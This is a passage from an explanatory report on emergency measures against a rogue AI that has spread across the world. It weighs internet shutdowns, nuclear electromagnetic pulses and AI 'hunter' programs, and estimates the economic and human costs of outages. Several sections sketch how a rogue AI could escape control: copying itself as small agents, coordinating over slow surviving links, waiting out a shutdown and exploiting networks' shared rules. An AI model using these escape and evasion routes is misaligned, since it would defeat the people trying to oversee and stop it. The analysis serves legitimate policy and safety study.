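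In 2005 a contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, agreed with the critics that the scale-free model did not describe the internet, but had seen no refutation of the experiments in which real maps broke into pieces when their hubs were removed. The explanation of the measurement errors resolves this objection for maps of routers, but less fully for the map that Albert and colleagues used, in which each point was a whole network. Willinger and colleagues consider the data for such maps inadequate too, but some providers really are far larger than others and carry traffic for thousands of smaller networks.

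Deleting a large provider from the map means that all its equipment, perhaps in dozens of countries, stops at once. A fire or a broken cable could not cause that, but an order from the company's management or a fault in the software that controls its routers might. The fragility that Albert and colleagues found is therefore mostly a vulnerability to decisions and software errors at large companies, rather than to physical damage.

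More recent models leave the question open. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* finds, in three maps of the internet's networks, that the number of links at each point is not enough to predict how well a map survives an attack, which supports Doyle's side. *An Internet-Oriented Multilayer Network Model Characterization and Robustness Analysis Method* adds to its model the services and users that depend on the equipment, and still finds that the internet tolerates random damage better than deliberate damage. The map from 2000 is out of date, since the internet has grown more than tenfold and large companies have built many private links that public maps miss.

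Doyle and colleagues think the internet's real weakness is its shared rules. The internet copes well when parts disappear, because routers send data around them, but much worse when parts stay on and misbehave, such as computers that spread worms or flood others with traffic. Willinger and colleagues trace this to the original designers' assumption that every connected computer could be trusted. A government that wanted to stop the internet quickly would therefore have more success interfering with the rules than cutting cables, but a rogue AI skilled at hacking could exploit the same weakness.

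### Why one country can disconnect itself

National governments have shut down the internet within their own borders many times. In late January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online several days longer than the rest. In November 2019, Iran cut off nearly all traffic with other countries for about a week, while some domestic services continued on its national network.

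io9 cites Egypt's quick recovery as evidence that people will always scramble to repair the internet. But the Egyptian network wasn't broken. It came back when the government allowed it to, which is better evidence that a government can keep a country offline for as long as it is willing to bear the cost.

A national shutdown is easier than a global one mainly because one government has authority over all the companies involved. It licenses the providers and can send police to their offices. In many countries only a few companies own the international connections, so officials may need to give only a few orders. The government can also keep its own communications running, and the rest of the world is still online and can help restore service afterwards.

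Government shutdowns also don't usually need to be complete. A government trying to stop protesters from organising doesn't mind if one person in a hundred gets around the block. A shutdown meant to isolate a rogue AI would have to be much more thorough, because an agent made of text files needs to send only about 50 kilobytes to start again elsewhere. During Iran's shutdown, copies inside the country could also have kept exchanging messages over the national network.

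A global shutdown would require nearly every government to give the same order at about the same time. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all would comply is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. But governments don't decide independently. A treaty could lead most of them to comply together, and a refusal by one great power could lead its rivals to refuse as well. A country might reasonably fear that an enemy would stay connected and gain a military advantage, which was Warwick's worry about switching off defence systems.

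Somebody would also have to keep the internet off while billions of people wanted it back. Hendricks described how they might use satellites and small radio transmitters to join its surviving pieces into larger ones. He thought the internet would survive as long as people were left to rebuild it. This is an exaggeration, since home-made radio links could never replace the undersea cables, but a few slow links might be enough for an AI.

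### What a global shutdown would take

According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer took up the subject because he had noticed that people discussing catastrophic AI "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or what else they would destroy. He set out what would have to be true for each option to succeed.

His scenario is extreme. The AI has spread around the world or is about to, it can survive without people to maintain its machines, and it is an imminent threat to humanity and the US government. He considers only measures that the United States could take by itself at short notice. For an internet shutdown, he examines three general approaches:

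| Approach | What would have to be true | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop networks from exchanging routes | The US government could quickly gain control of nearly all the largest providers worldwide, and the AI could not manage without them | Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
| Stop the directory | The government could control all 12 root-server organisations, the AI would need names to find other machines, and stored copies of the directory would not be enough | The AI could use numerical addresses or its own copy of the directory |
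| Disconnect the equipment | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries would act together | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Vermeer thinks the directory would be the easiest of these to stop, since most of the organisations that run the root servers are American and the others are in allied countries. Stopping it might also be the least useful, because the directory exists for people's convenience. Interfering with routes would affect an AI more, but the many companies involved have different policies, and monitoring systems would probably detect such a large disturbance and start reversing it automatically.

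He considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to stop a rogue AI. Engineers would first have to rebuild much of the internet so that people could disconnect it quickly. That would give the internet a central switch, which it doesn't have now, and anyone who broke into it could cause a disastrous shutdown.

A partial shutdown could remove a lot of capacity and perhaps isolate whole regions. This would hinder large models more than small agents. If connections slowed from one gigabit per second to a hundredth of that, the model that Palisade's agents copied would take more than a day to send instead of 16 minutes. Short messages between copies would hardly be affected, so the copies could keep coordinating even if the AI spread more slowly.

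Vermeer's conclusions are gloomy partly because he assumes that the United States acts alone and without preparation. He says other options might exist if governments and companies had already agreed on what to do. Large providers in many countries could, for instance, arrange in advance how to verify an emergency request and whom to call. RAND has rehearsed part of the decision in Washington. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

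### Cut off but still running

Even a perfect internet shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". A copy with its own weights could no longer contact distant copies or break into distant machines, but it could still use everything on its local network. In a large data centre, that might include thousands of chips where it could start more copies.

A shutdown would disable text-file agents most completely, because they could no longer reach the model they call. But a model company can often stop these agents without disconnecting anybody else.

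People would then have to find the remaining copies without the internet. Security teams could not search distant machines, send out software fixes or easily compare findings. Many telephone systems use the same cables and equipment as the internet, so even arranging a meeting could be difficult. Staff would have to visit buildings, using lists printed beforehand or carried on disks.

In the growth model, a shutdown lowers both r, the rate at which copies make new ones, and d, the rate at which people remove them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the shutdown stops all copying. If people could still remove 12.5% of the remaining copies per day, one would be left after about 55 days. If they had to work without the internet and could remove only 1% per day, it would take nearly two years. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a shutdown could prolong the emergency if it hampered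 the search too much. Reconnecting early would also be risky, because a few surviving copies could begin to spread again.

A shutdown would be most useful as a short pause while an AI was spreading very fast, provided the search teams had prepared to work offline. It would be nearly useless against an AI that had already reached every machine it was targeting and could wait out the shutdown.

### Nuclear pulses

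A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a wide area without its blast reaching the ground. Its radiation knocks electrons loose from molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the moving electrons produce a powerful electromagnetic pulse. Wires on the ground act as antennas and pick up a sudden voltage, which is usually higher in longer wires.

The United States produced such a pulse in 1962, when it detonated a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 112.ua. The pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Vermeer asks whether the United States could use the same effect to destroy the computers and power equipment that a rogue AI depends on. He thinks four things would have to be true for this to work.

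The pulse would have to damage the right equipment, and nobody knows whether it would. Its strength near the centre can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside by a factor of ten, which would lower that voltage to about 50. Many data centres are roughly this kind of building, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. The power grid would be easier to damage than the chips because its wires are very long.

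There would have to be enough weapons and a way to deliver them. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field is strong over only about 100,000. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering just a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

Vermeer calls this an extreme notional example, and fewer detonations would be needed if a weaker field were enough. But the detonations would not cover the other nine-tenths of the land, and they could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they would need far fewer detonations, but they could then cut the power to those buildings instead.

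The pulses would also have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people. Losing the power grid could kill a great many people, and the survivors would lose the computers and communications they needed to keep fighting. An AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover first.

Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. American warheads exploding over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might have only minutes to decide whether to believe an explanation about a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met, especially if the pulses have to cover the world.

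### Setting machines against machines

The remaining option is to use other programs against the rogue AI. In 2000, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva replied in the journal *Human Physiology* to Warwick's book *March of the Machines*, arguing that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines to fight them. They regarded machines as artificial extensions of human organs, and expected people to program AI systems to share human goals. They thought a few systems might go wrong, but that this would be much like the existing problem of human maniacs.

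The comparison with maniacs leaves out that an AI might copy itself, which a person cannot do. The idea of using machines against machines has more support. Companies already use AI to detect AI attacks, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and police have used a botnet's own update system to remove it. But Hugging Face was defending its own computers, and the police had first taken over the botnet's control servers, which a rogue AI might not have.

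Vermeer considers two kinds of self-spreading program. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could be, because the rogue AI in his scenario already has that ability.

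The vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. They would ideally have an off switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without the switch, people might defeat one self-copying program and be left with another. Vermeer suggests that in a sufficiently bad emergency, people might accept this and worry about the vermin later.

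A hunter would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and still remain under human control. Vermeer is unsure whether it can be both, since the restrictions that keep it under control might also make it slower or less inventive than its opponent. Medvedev and Aldasheva largely assumed that the other machines would be loyal. But if people knew how to build a highly capable and reliably obedient AI, they would have been less likely to end up with a rogue one.

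The hunter would have a large advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. Mainly for this reason, the idea seems more promising than Vermeer's other last resorts. He also rates AI tools as relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The hunter would lose this advantage if the rogue AI had already taken over large data centres.

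A well-meant program can also do harm while working as intended. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Blaster used. Welchia's search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was meant to help. A program hunting for an AI would need to enter millions of private computers without permission, including some in hospitals and power stations, where even a brief interruption could be dangerous.

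Vermeer suggests combining the options, with AI tools attacking the rogue AI first and an internet shutdown then limiting its ability to spread again. The order matters because the tools need the internet too. If governments disconnected everything first, the tools could reach only the copies on networks they were still connected to, and people would have to carry the tools to the rest by hand.

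## What do internet outages cost?

Nobody has shut down the whole internet, so estimates of what that would cost start from smaller events, usually a government disconnecting its own country or a fault at one large company. Cost estimates for these events vary widely. For Iran's long shutdown in 2026, published figures range from about $2 million to $80 million a day, mostly because they measure different things.

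### A share of output for each day offline

The simplest way to estimate the cost of an outage is to multiply the value of what an economy produces online each day by the number of days without a connection. Economists measure total production by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the goods and services a country produces, usually in a year.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, used a version of this method in a study he summarised for CircleID (2016). He estimated that 81 short shutdowns in 19 countries cost at least $2.4 billion in a year. His formula combines the length of each shutdown with the size of the digital economy, the share of people online and a multiplier for knock-on effects. NetBlocks, a group that monitors shutdowns, later based its public calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, partly on this formula. NetBlocks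 calls the calculator's results "rough estimates".

The consulting firm Deloitte took a less direct route. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) derives the cost of a day offline from research on economic growth:

1. Deloitte had previously found that doubling a country's mobile data use raised the annual growth of GDP per person by half a percentage point on average, and by more in some countries.
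2. It assumed that losing all mobile data would do as much harm as doubling it did good.
3. It divided the annual loss by 365 to get the loss for one day.
4. It added an amount for fixed connections, using research on how fixed and mobile lines affect growth.

In Deloitte's examples, a day offline costs a highly connected country 1.9% of that day's GDP, a country with medium connectivity 1%, and one with low connectivity 0.4%.

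The second step is the weakest. A household might benefit only slightly from doubling its water supply but would be in serious trouble if it lost all its water. Because Deloitte divides by 365, its method implies that a highly connected country could spend a whole year offline and lose only 1.9% of its output, about what a rich country gains in a year of ordinary growth. Deloitte itself warns that long shutdowns would probably do much more harm, and that its figure may be an upper bound for very short ones.

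Deloitte also compared its result with two other ways of valuing the internet, one based on spending on internet-related goods and services and the other on the link between broadband access and GDP. For highly connected countries, these methods gave daily losses about two and three times as large.

Facebook, which loses advertising revenue when a government blocks it, paid for Deloitte's study. The Global Network Initiative, to which Facebook belonged, then presented the result as more certain than it was. Its *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* said that a highly connected country would lose "at least 1.9%" of its daily GDP, although Deloitte had described its estimate as a possible upper bound.

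Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives the largest published totals. Using the NetBlocks calculator, it estimates that the year's 212 government shutdowns, in 28 countries, cost $19.7 billion worldwide, including $11.9 billion for Russia. About $3.7 billion of the Russian figure is for a restriction that let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites. Top10VPN counted these sites as completely unavailable and calls the result a high-level approximation.

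Top10VPN counts the cost of a social media block for only the first 365 days because it assumes that people have moved to other services by then. People surely start moving much earlier, so the later months of a long block probably cost less than the first ones.

Top10VPN opposes shutdowns and reviews VPNs, services that many people buy to get around government blocks. NetBlocks is also open about wanting to influence governments. Its announcement of the calculator described some governments as threatening internet freedom, and one of its advocacy managers hoped the figures would make them "think twice".

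 That doesn't make the estimates wrong, but neither group has much reason to look for a lower one.

### Comparing countries over time

Governments usually shut down the internet during protests, wars and coups, which also damage the economy. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) argue that formulas like West's may overestimate the cost of a shutdown because it is unclear whether they exclude this other damage. All three work for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access. They tried to separate the effect of shutdowns from the effects of these events statistically, using data from 92 countries.

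They first predict shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. They then test whether countries with more predicted shutdown time have lower GDP, higher unemployment or less foreign investment, after adjusting for factors such as inflation and the share of people living in cities.

The separation works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making a new shutdown more likely. That is doubtful, since an uncertain election can deter investors even if everybody stays online. Conflict is also one of the predictors, but the published second-stage adjustments do not include it, so the estimated cost of the shutdown may include some of the damage from fighting.

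Tagat and colleagues find that each extra day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person on average. That figure probably reflects other problems shared by countries with long shutdowns, because it is too large to be the direct loss from one day offline. The average person in the world produces only about $40 of output a day, or roughly $70 after adjusting for local prices.

The Internet Society's public calculator, NetLoss, uses the same general approach but can give a far smaller answer. In its description of the method, the Internet Society (2025) works through a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021:

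0.00085 × $27.9 billion × 10 days × 0.35 ≈ $83 million

The first number is the estimated share of output lost per day, and the second is India's daily output, adjusted for local prices. The 0.35 is the share of the year's shutdowns that were national or regional, while the rest blocked only particular services. This last step is odd, because the damage from a total shutdown shouldn't depend on how many other shutdowns were total.

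The result is about 0.03% of India's output over the ten days. Deloitte placed India among countries with low connectivity, and its figure for that group is more than ten times as high. The result is also less than one cent per person per day, compared with $86.58 in *Net Loss*. The Indian example is only an illustration, but a method that can produce both numbers isn't yet reliable enough to estimate the cost of a shutdown.

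NetLoss also estimates lost jobs, by applying a similar calculation to the unemployment rate and the size of the workforce. Broadband Breakfast's *New Tool Measures Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* reports its estimate for a five-day outage in Sudan in April 2023: more than $4 million and 560 jobs lost. Civil war broke out in Sudan that month, so it is hard to see how anyone could attribute 560 job losses to the outage.

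The Internet Society built NetLoss partly to help campaigners show governments the harm that shutdowns do. Its figure for India is low, even though a high one would have served that purpose better.

### What people would want to be paid

GDP leaves out much of what people get from the internet, because they don't pay for it. A free online map that saves somebody an hour adds almost nothing to GDP. If that map stops working and they buy a paper one, GDP rises by the full price of the paper map.

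Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this missing value in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They offered people a choice between keeping an online service and giving it up for a fixed time in return for money, and varied the amount to find the price at which half would agree.

In one experiment, the median American user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016, and about $38 in 2017. The researchers carried out the offer for some participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly. In larger surveys without real payments, the median respondent wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps.

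The price for search engines is $48 a day. If each of roughly 265 million American adults valued search that highly, a day without it would cost them nearly $13 billion in total. Deloitte's estimate for losing the entire internet for a day, 1.9% of American daily GDP, is only about $1.6 billion.

The $13 billion figure is very rough. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and probably few respondents had ever gone a year without search. Adding the prices of different services together would also be wrong, because services can replace one another. Someone who loses only email can send messages another way, but not if every service stops at once. The study still shows that a loss can matter a great deal to the people who suffer it even when it has little effect on output figures.

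### Five days in Egypt and 88 in Iran

In 2011, Egypt, a country of about 80 million people, shut down its internet for five days. Brookings' *From the Arab Spring to cheating students in India* (2016) gives the usual estimate of the cost, $90 million. That is $18 million a day, or nearly 3% of Egypt's daily output. The figure originally came from the OECD, which counted lost telephone and internet revenue but left out related losses in tourism, call centres and online shopping.

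Iran has since had a much longer shutdown. The government cut off the internet in January 2026 during mass protests, and was beginning to restore it when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The government then cut it off again until late May. UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout* cites NetBlocks' count of 2,093 hours for this second shutdown, which made it the longest nationwide shutdown on record. It affected about 90 million people, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

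Several organisations and officials estimated the daily cost. Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War* gives the communications ministry's count of lost revenue, and Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes an industry guild official. Independent Persian reports NetBlocks' estimate. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the fact-checking group Factnameh (2026), gives the group's own calculation and an estimate by Afshin Kolahi, an official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce.

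| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry, for the war | Lost revenue of digital businesses | $2.2 million |
| Communications ministry, for January | Lost business revenue | About $11 million |
| Industry guild official | Direct, indirect and opportunity losses | $10–15 million |
| NetBlocks | Direct losses | $37 million |
| Factnameh | The entire output of the digital economy | $40 million |
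| Kolahi | Direct losses | $30–40 million |
| Kolahi | Direct and indirect losses | $70–80 million |

Factnameh's calculation is the easiest to follow. Iran's GDP is about $371 billion a year, or $1.02 billion a day, and officials put the digital economy at about 4% of it:

4% × $1.02 billion ≈ $40 million a day

NetBlocks' estimate is almost the same, but it also starts from the size of the digital economy, so the agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right. Both could be too high, because some digital businesses kept working, or too low, because businesses outside the digital economy also suffered losses.

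The disagreement over "direct" losses is partly about what the word covers. In January the communications minister estimated that shutdowns cost the core of the digital economy 500 billion tomans a day, about $3 million to $4 million, and the whole digital economy ten times as much, including side effects. Kolahi's figure for direct losses is about the same as the minister's figure with side effects, and the minister's figure for the core is close to the ministry's later count.

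The ministry's estimate of the daily cost fell by about 80% between the two shutdowns, from $11 million to $2.2 million. The ministry credits preparations made after the first shutdown. Many large businesses had moved their databases to data centres inside Iran, and the country's domestic network continued to carry banking, transport and health services during the war. The ministry has an interest in showing that its network did well, but its explanation is plausible. A country that can keep its banks connected has not lost the internet in the way that step 3 of the argument assumes.

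Other people had far less protection. A programmer quoted in Al-Monitor's *Greetings after 88 days Iranians reconnect after long internet shutdown* (2026) said that people who sold goods through Instagram and Telegram because they couldn't afford to rent a shop "lost everything during this blackout". The Associated Press reports that Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly a hundred times the price before the protests, when $2.25 bought about 30 gigabytes. This supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that people value some online services far more than they normally pay for them.

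Iran's GDP figures don't show how much the shutdown alone cost. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran economy contracts during US war* (2026) reports that GDP from late March to late June was 10.1% lower than a year earlier. The shutdown covered about 67 days of that quarter. At NetBlocks' rate, those days would have cost $2.5 billion, or 2.7% of a normal quarter's output, which is about one-fourth of the fall in GDP. At Kolahi's higher rate, they would account for about half. But Iran was also being bombed and blockaded, and Dominican Republic Post's *How oil, gas losses have shrunk Iran’s GDP by 10 percent* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry was hit hardest.

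Losses continued after Iran's internet service returned. Connectivity was then about 86% of normal, but traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. A gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that he had lost much of the audience he had spent years building. Multiplying a daily cost by the 88 days of the outage leaves out these later losses.

### When the computers fail and the network works

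On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made about 8.5 million Windows computers crash and fail to restart. The internet still worked normally, unlike in the Egypt and Iran outages, which cut people's connections but left their computers working. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

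The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. It worked out which large companies the failure had affected, how long each was disrupted and how much revenue depended on the failed computers. It estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this.

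Insurers have good reason to estimate outage costs accurately, because they lose money if they charge too little for cover. But they also benefit when publicity about their estimates makes companies worry about outages. Their figures leave out households and most small businesses. Many policies also pay nothing for roughly the first eight hours, so a short outage can cost businesses a great deal without producing many claims.

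The large cloud outages of late 2025 fall between a lost connection and a failed computer. On 20 October, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, removed the address of an important database service in Virginia from the directory that other programs use to find it. The database's computers were still running, but programs could not reach them, and the resulting problems disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours. Even CyberCube, which sells models of such risks to insurers, could only narrow its estimate of insured losses to between $38 million and $581 million.

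Nine days later, a mistaken change to the system that directs users to Microsoft's cloud services disrupted airlines, shops and games for about eight hours. On 18 November, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The cables and users' computers kept working in both cases.

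*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes another series of failures between 11 and 17 November. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The aviation fault was a lost connection inside one agency, and the public internet kept working while flights were grounded.

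| Case | What failed | Duration | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Connection | About 5 days | About 80 million people | $90 million |
| Iran, January 2026 | Connection | About 10 days completely offline | About 90 million people | $111 million in lost revenue |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Connection to other countries | 88 days | About 90 million people | $3.3 billion in direct losses, according to NetBlocks |
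| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Computers | Hours to several days | About 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for large American companies |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Directory inside a cloud service | About 15 hours | Thousands of companies | $38–581 million in insured losses |

Disabling the network causes different damage from disabling computers, although the two are treated as nearly the same in the four-step argument. A hospital that loses its connection can still read the records stored in the building, but not if its computers won't start. None of these cases combined a complete loss of the network with widespread computer failure, so they offer little guidance on what would happen if governments disabled both.

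### One day offline for the whole world

Applying Deloitte's percentage to the whole world is easy. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $329 billion a day. If every country lost 1.9% of its daily output, as Deloitte estimates for highly connected ones, the cost would be:

1.9% × $329 billion ≈ $6.2 billion a day

This is less than a dollar for each person on Earth. Deloitte's two alternative methods would give about $12 billion and $21 billion.

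The $6.2 billion figure is surely far too low for a global internet shutdown. It is only slightly more than Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike failure, which affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, and that estimate covers only large American companies.

The figure is so low partly because researchers have mostly studied short shutdowns. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* counts 916 shutdowns, of which 70.8% lasted a day or less and only 4.6% more than 30 days. In a longer shutdown, the daily cost may rise as businesses run out of stock, cash and workarounds. Deloitte cites a study of car-parts and electrical companies in the American Midwest, which estimated that losses from a ten-day outage would be greatest towards the end. During the January shutdown, Iran's government said that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks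 without a connection, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Adaptation can lower the daily cost, as the ministry's figures suggest, but Iran had weeks to adapt between its two shutdowns.

Help from outside also kept costs down. Even at the height of Iran's shutdown, senior officials had SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet, and the government later extended access to selected businesses. Foreign banks, suppliers and software companies were still working. An Iranian company could move its data to a domestic data centre because the domestic network was running, and families abroad could still find ways to send money. In a global shutdown, no country could rely on a working internet elsewhere, and every country would need the same engineers, spare parts and satellite phones at once.

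Estimates can also be too high or too low because of how they treat postponed sales. If somebody who can't order a coat on Monday orders it on Tuesday, the shop loses very little, but NetBlocks and Factnameh would count Monday's sale as lost. Deloitte's figures come from annual growth, so they should leave out purchases made a day late, but they can also miss large losses on a single day. An airline can't sell Monday's empty seats on Tuesday, and a customer who finds another supplier during an outage may not come back.

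It is more useful to estimate the cost of a single day from the share of output that would stop and how much of it people could make up afterwards. Both are uncertain, even for countries that have been through a shutdown. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the military restricted access for months, just over a third of companies in a World Bank survey cited by Tagat and colleagues said that limited internet access had severely constrained their work. Suppose that a global shutdown stopped a fifth of the world's output for one day, and that people later made up half of it. The lasting loss would be a tenth of $329 billion, or about $33 billion, more than five times the figure from Deloitte's percentage. If people made up nine-tenths, the loss would be only $6.6 billion. They could make up less of the loss from a longer shutdown.

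## Would losing global computing cause mass unemployment and hardship?

If the world permanently lost the internet but kept its computers and electricity, millions of people would probably lose their jobs within weeks. Most of them could find other work as older ways of doing business came back. If the electricity also failed for a year, many people might starve, which would be a far more serious problem than unemployment.

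After a permanent global loss, unlike the shutdowns in Egypt and Iran, service would not return and no country could get help from places that were still online. The loss could take three forms:

- Internet gone: data no longer travels between sites, but computers still work and can exchange data within one building.
- Computers gone: servers, office machines, phones and tills stop as well, but the electricity grid keeps running.
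- Power gone: the grid fails, and almost everything else fails with it.

### The internet gone, the computers working

On the first day, the most obvious problem would be paying for things. Some card terminals can store small payments and send them to the bank later, but most cash machines won't dispense cash if they can't check the customer's balance. Petrol pumps would work, though many stations could take only cash. Hospital staff could not reach records kept by a cloud company.

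The power would probably stay on. Many grid operators have private cables and radio links for controlling power stations and substations, and much of the equipment that balances supply and demand is automatic. If the private links failed too, engineers would have to visit substations and run them by hand, and blackouts would become much more likely.

Food would become urgent within the first week. Koster's *The Internet as existential threat* says a typical American city has only three days' supply because the internet lets shops rely on frequent deliveries. William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, gave the US House of Representatives about the same figure in 2008. Neither cited a measurement, and the figure presumably leaves out food people keep at home.

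Warehouses would still have food and lorries would still run, but managers would no longer receive a daily list of what each shop needed. They could send each shop its average order from the previous month. Some shops would run short of milk and others would throw it away, but most people would still have food.

Koster, an online game designer, fears a chain reaction in which tills fail, petrol stations close and lorries stop bringing food. A reader with experience in computer security commented on his essay that real systems are more varied, and that people would repair them before the failures ran out of control. The reader is probably right if the internet is the only thing lost, because a petrol station with electricity can take cash and record sales on paper.

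Employers would need another way to pay wages by the first payday. They could still calculate the wages, save the payment instructions on a disk and send it to the bank by van. British banks began paying wages in much this way in the late 1960s, using magnetic tapes.

People could also give one another credit. When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people went on writing cheques that nobody could cash, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. It helped that Ireland was a small country where people were used to cheques and expected the banks to reopen.

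By the end of the first month, many firms that sell only online would have closed, an outcome Iran's government feared during its January shutdown. Hospitals would be short of some medicines because ordering and tracking them would be slow. Fuel companies would have to deliver on fixed schedules, so some stations would run dry.

After a year, firms would be using couriers, printed catalogues and disks for much of what they now do online. They would also want to lay new private data links, but governments might forbid this because a surviving AI could use them.

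### The computers gone, the power on

Losing the world's computers as well as the internet might also cut off the power, because so many machines now contain computers. Schneier, in *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, describes a modern car as a system of more than 100 computers with four wheels and an engine, and describes ovens, cash machines and nuclear power stations in much the same way. If every chip in the world failed, the grid would fail almost at once. The power could stay on only if the small controllers inside pumps, vehicles and generators survived.

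Even then, banks would be unable to read anyone's balance on the first day, and airlines would ground most flights. Hospitals would postpone operations, as many did after the CrowdStrike failure, and doctors would have to treat unconscious patients without knowing their allergies. Ventilators would probably keep working because they have their own controllers.

During the first week, employers would struggle to pay anyone. American wages come to roughly $240 billion a week, which is more than the cash the country's banks keep in their branches and vaults. Employers might give everyone the same amount in cash, or written promises to pay. Warehouse staff would have to search for goods on foot, in buildings where a computer had decided where to put each item.

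Fuel could be the worst problem within a month. Operators run a refinery from screens in a control room, and without the screens they would have to shut it down. If governments rationed existing fuel stocks, essential lorries might keep moving for some weeks. Power stations and the centres that balance the grid also rely on computers, so electricity could become unreliable well before the fuel ran out.

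After a year, clerks with ledgers and filing cabinets could be doing the simpler tasks again. Making new computers would be much harder, because chip factories are themselves full of computers.

The hardship would depend a lot on why the computers were gone. If governments had only ordered people to turn them off, most would still work. Officials could then let refineries and hospitals turn some back on, though the rogue AI might still be on the disks.

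### The power gone as well

Venezuela lost most of its electricity for about a week in March 2019. The Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, reported at least 26 deaths in hospitals, where dialysis machines and ventilators for premature babies failed. Water pumps stopped, and people collected water from leaking drainage pipes. About 2,000 tonnes of meat rotted in the first two days, and looters raided hundreds of shops. *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that many petrol stations could not operate and the state oil company could not export crude oil.

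Venezuela's hospitals and power stations were already in a bad state, so a richer country might cope better with the first week. It would probably start with more generators, for example, but *What are cascading disasters?* cites studies that found diesel generators too few and too unreliable to replace the grid.

Over the first month, generators would run out of fuel, because refineries and the pumps at petrol stations need electricity. Cities would have little clean water and no working sewage pumps, so disease would spread. Money would be less useful than goods to trade. After the first month, survival would depend mainly on the next harvest.

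Most blackouts end long before then. *What are cascading disasters?* reports that wide-area power failures happen about once a year worldwide and that engineers usually need days or weeks to repair them. A blackout could last much longer if it damaged the large transformers needed to send electricity over long distances. Even when factories had electricity, an American factory took one to two years to deliver such a transformer and an order from abroad took nearly three, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (Weiss and Weiss, 2019).

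Smaller attacks have done less lasting damage. In 2013, a sniper attack disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California, and the repairs and improvements took about a month, according to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*.

A government that switched off the grid would leave the transformers intact. Engineers could restart the grid in stages, beginning with the power stations that can start without outside electricity. A year-long blackout is more likely if people destroy equipment, for instance by using nuclear electromagnetic pulses against the AI.

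### Why a small industry can matter so much

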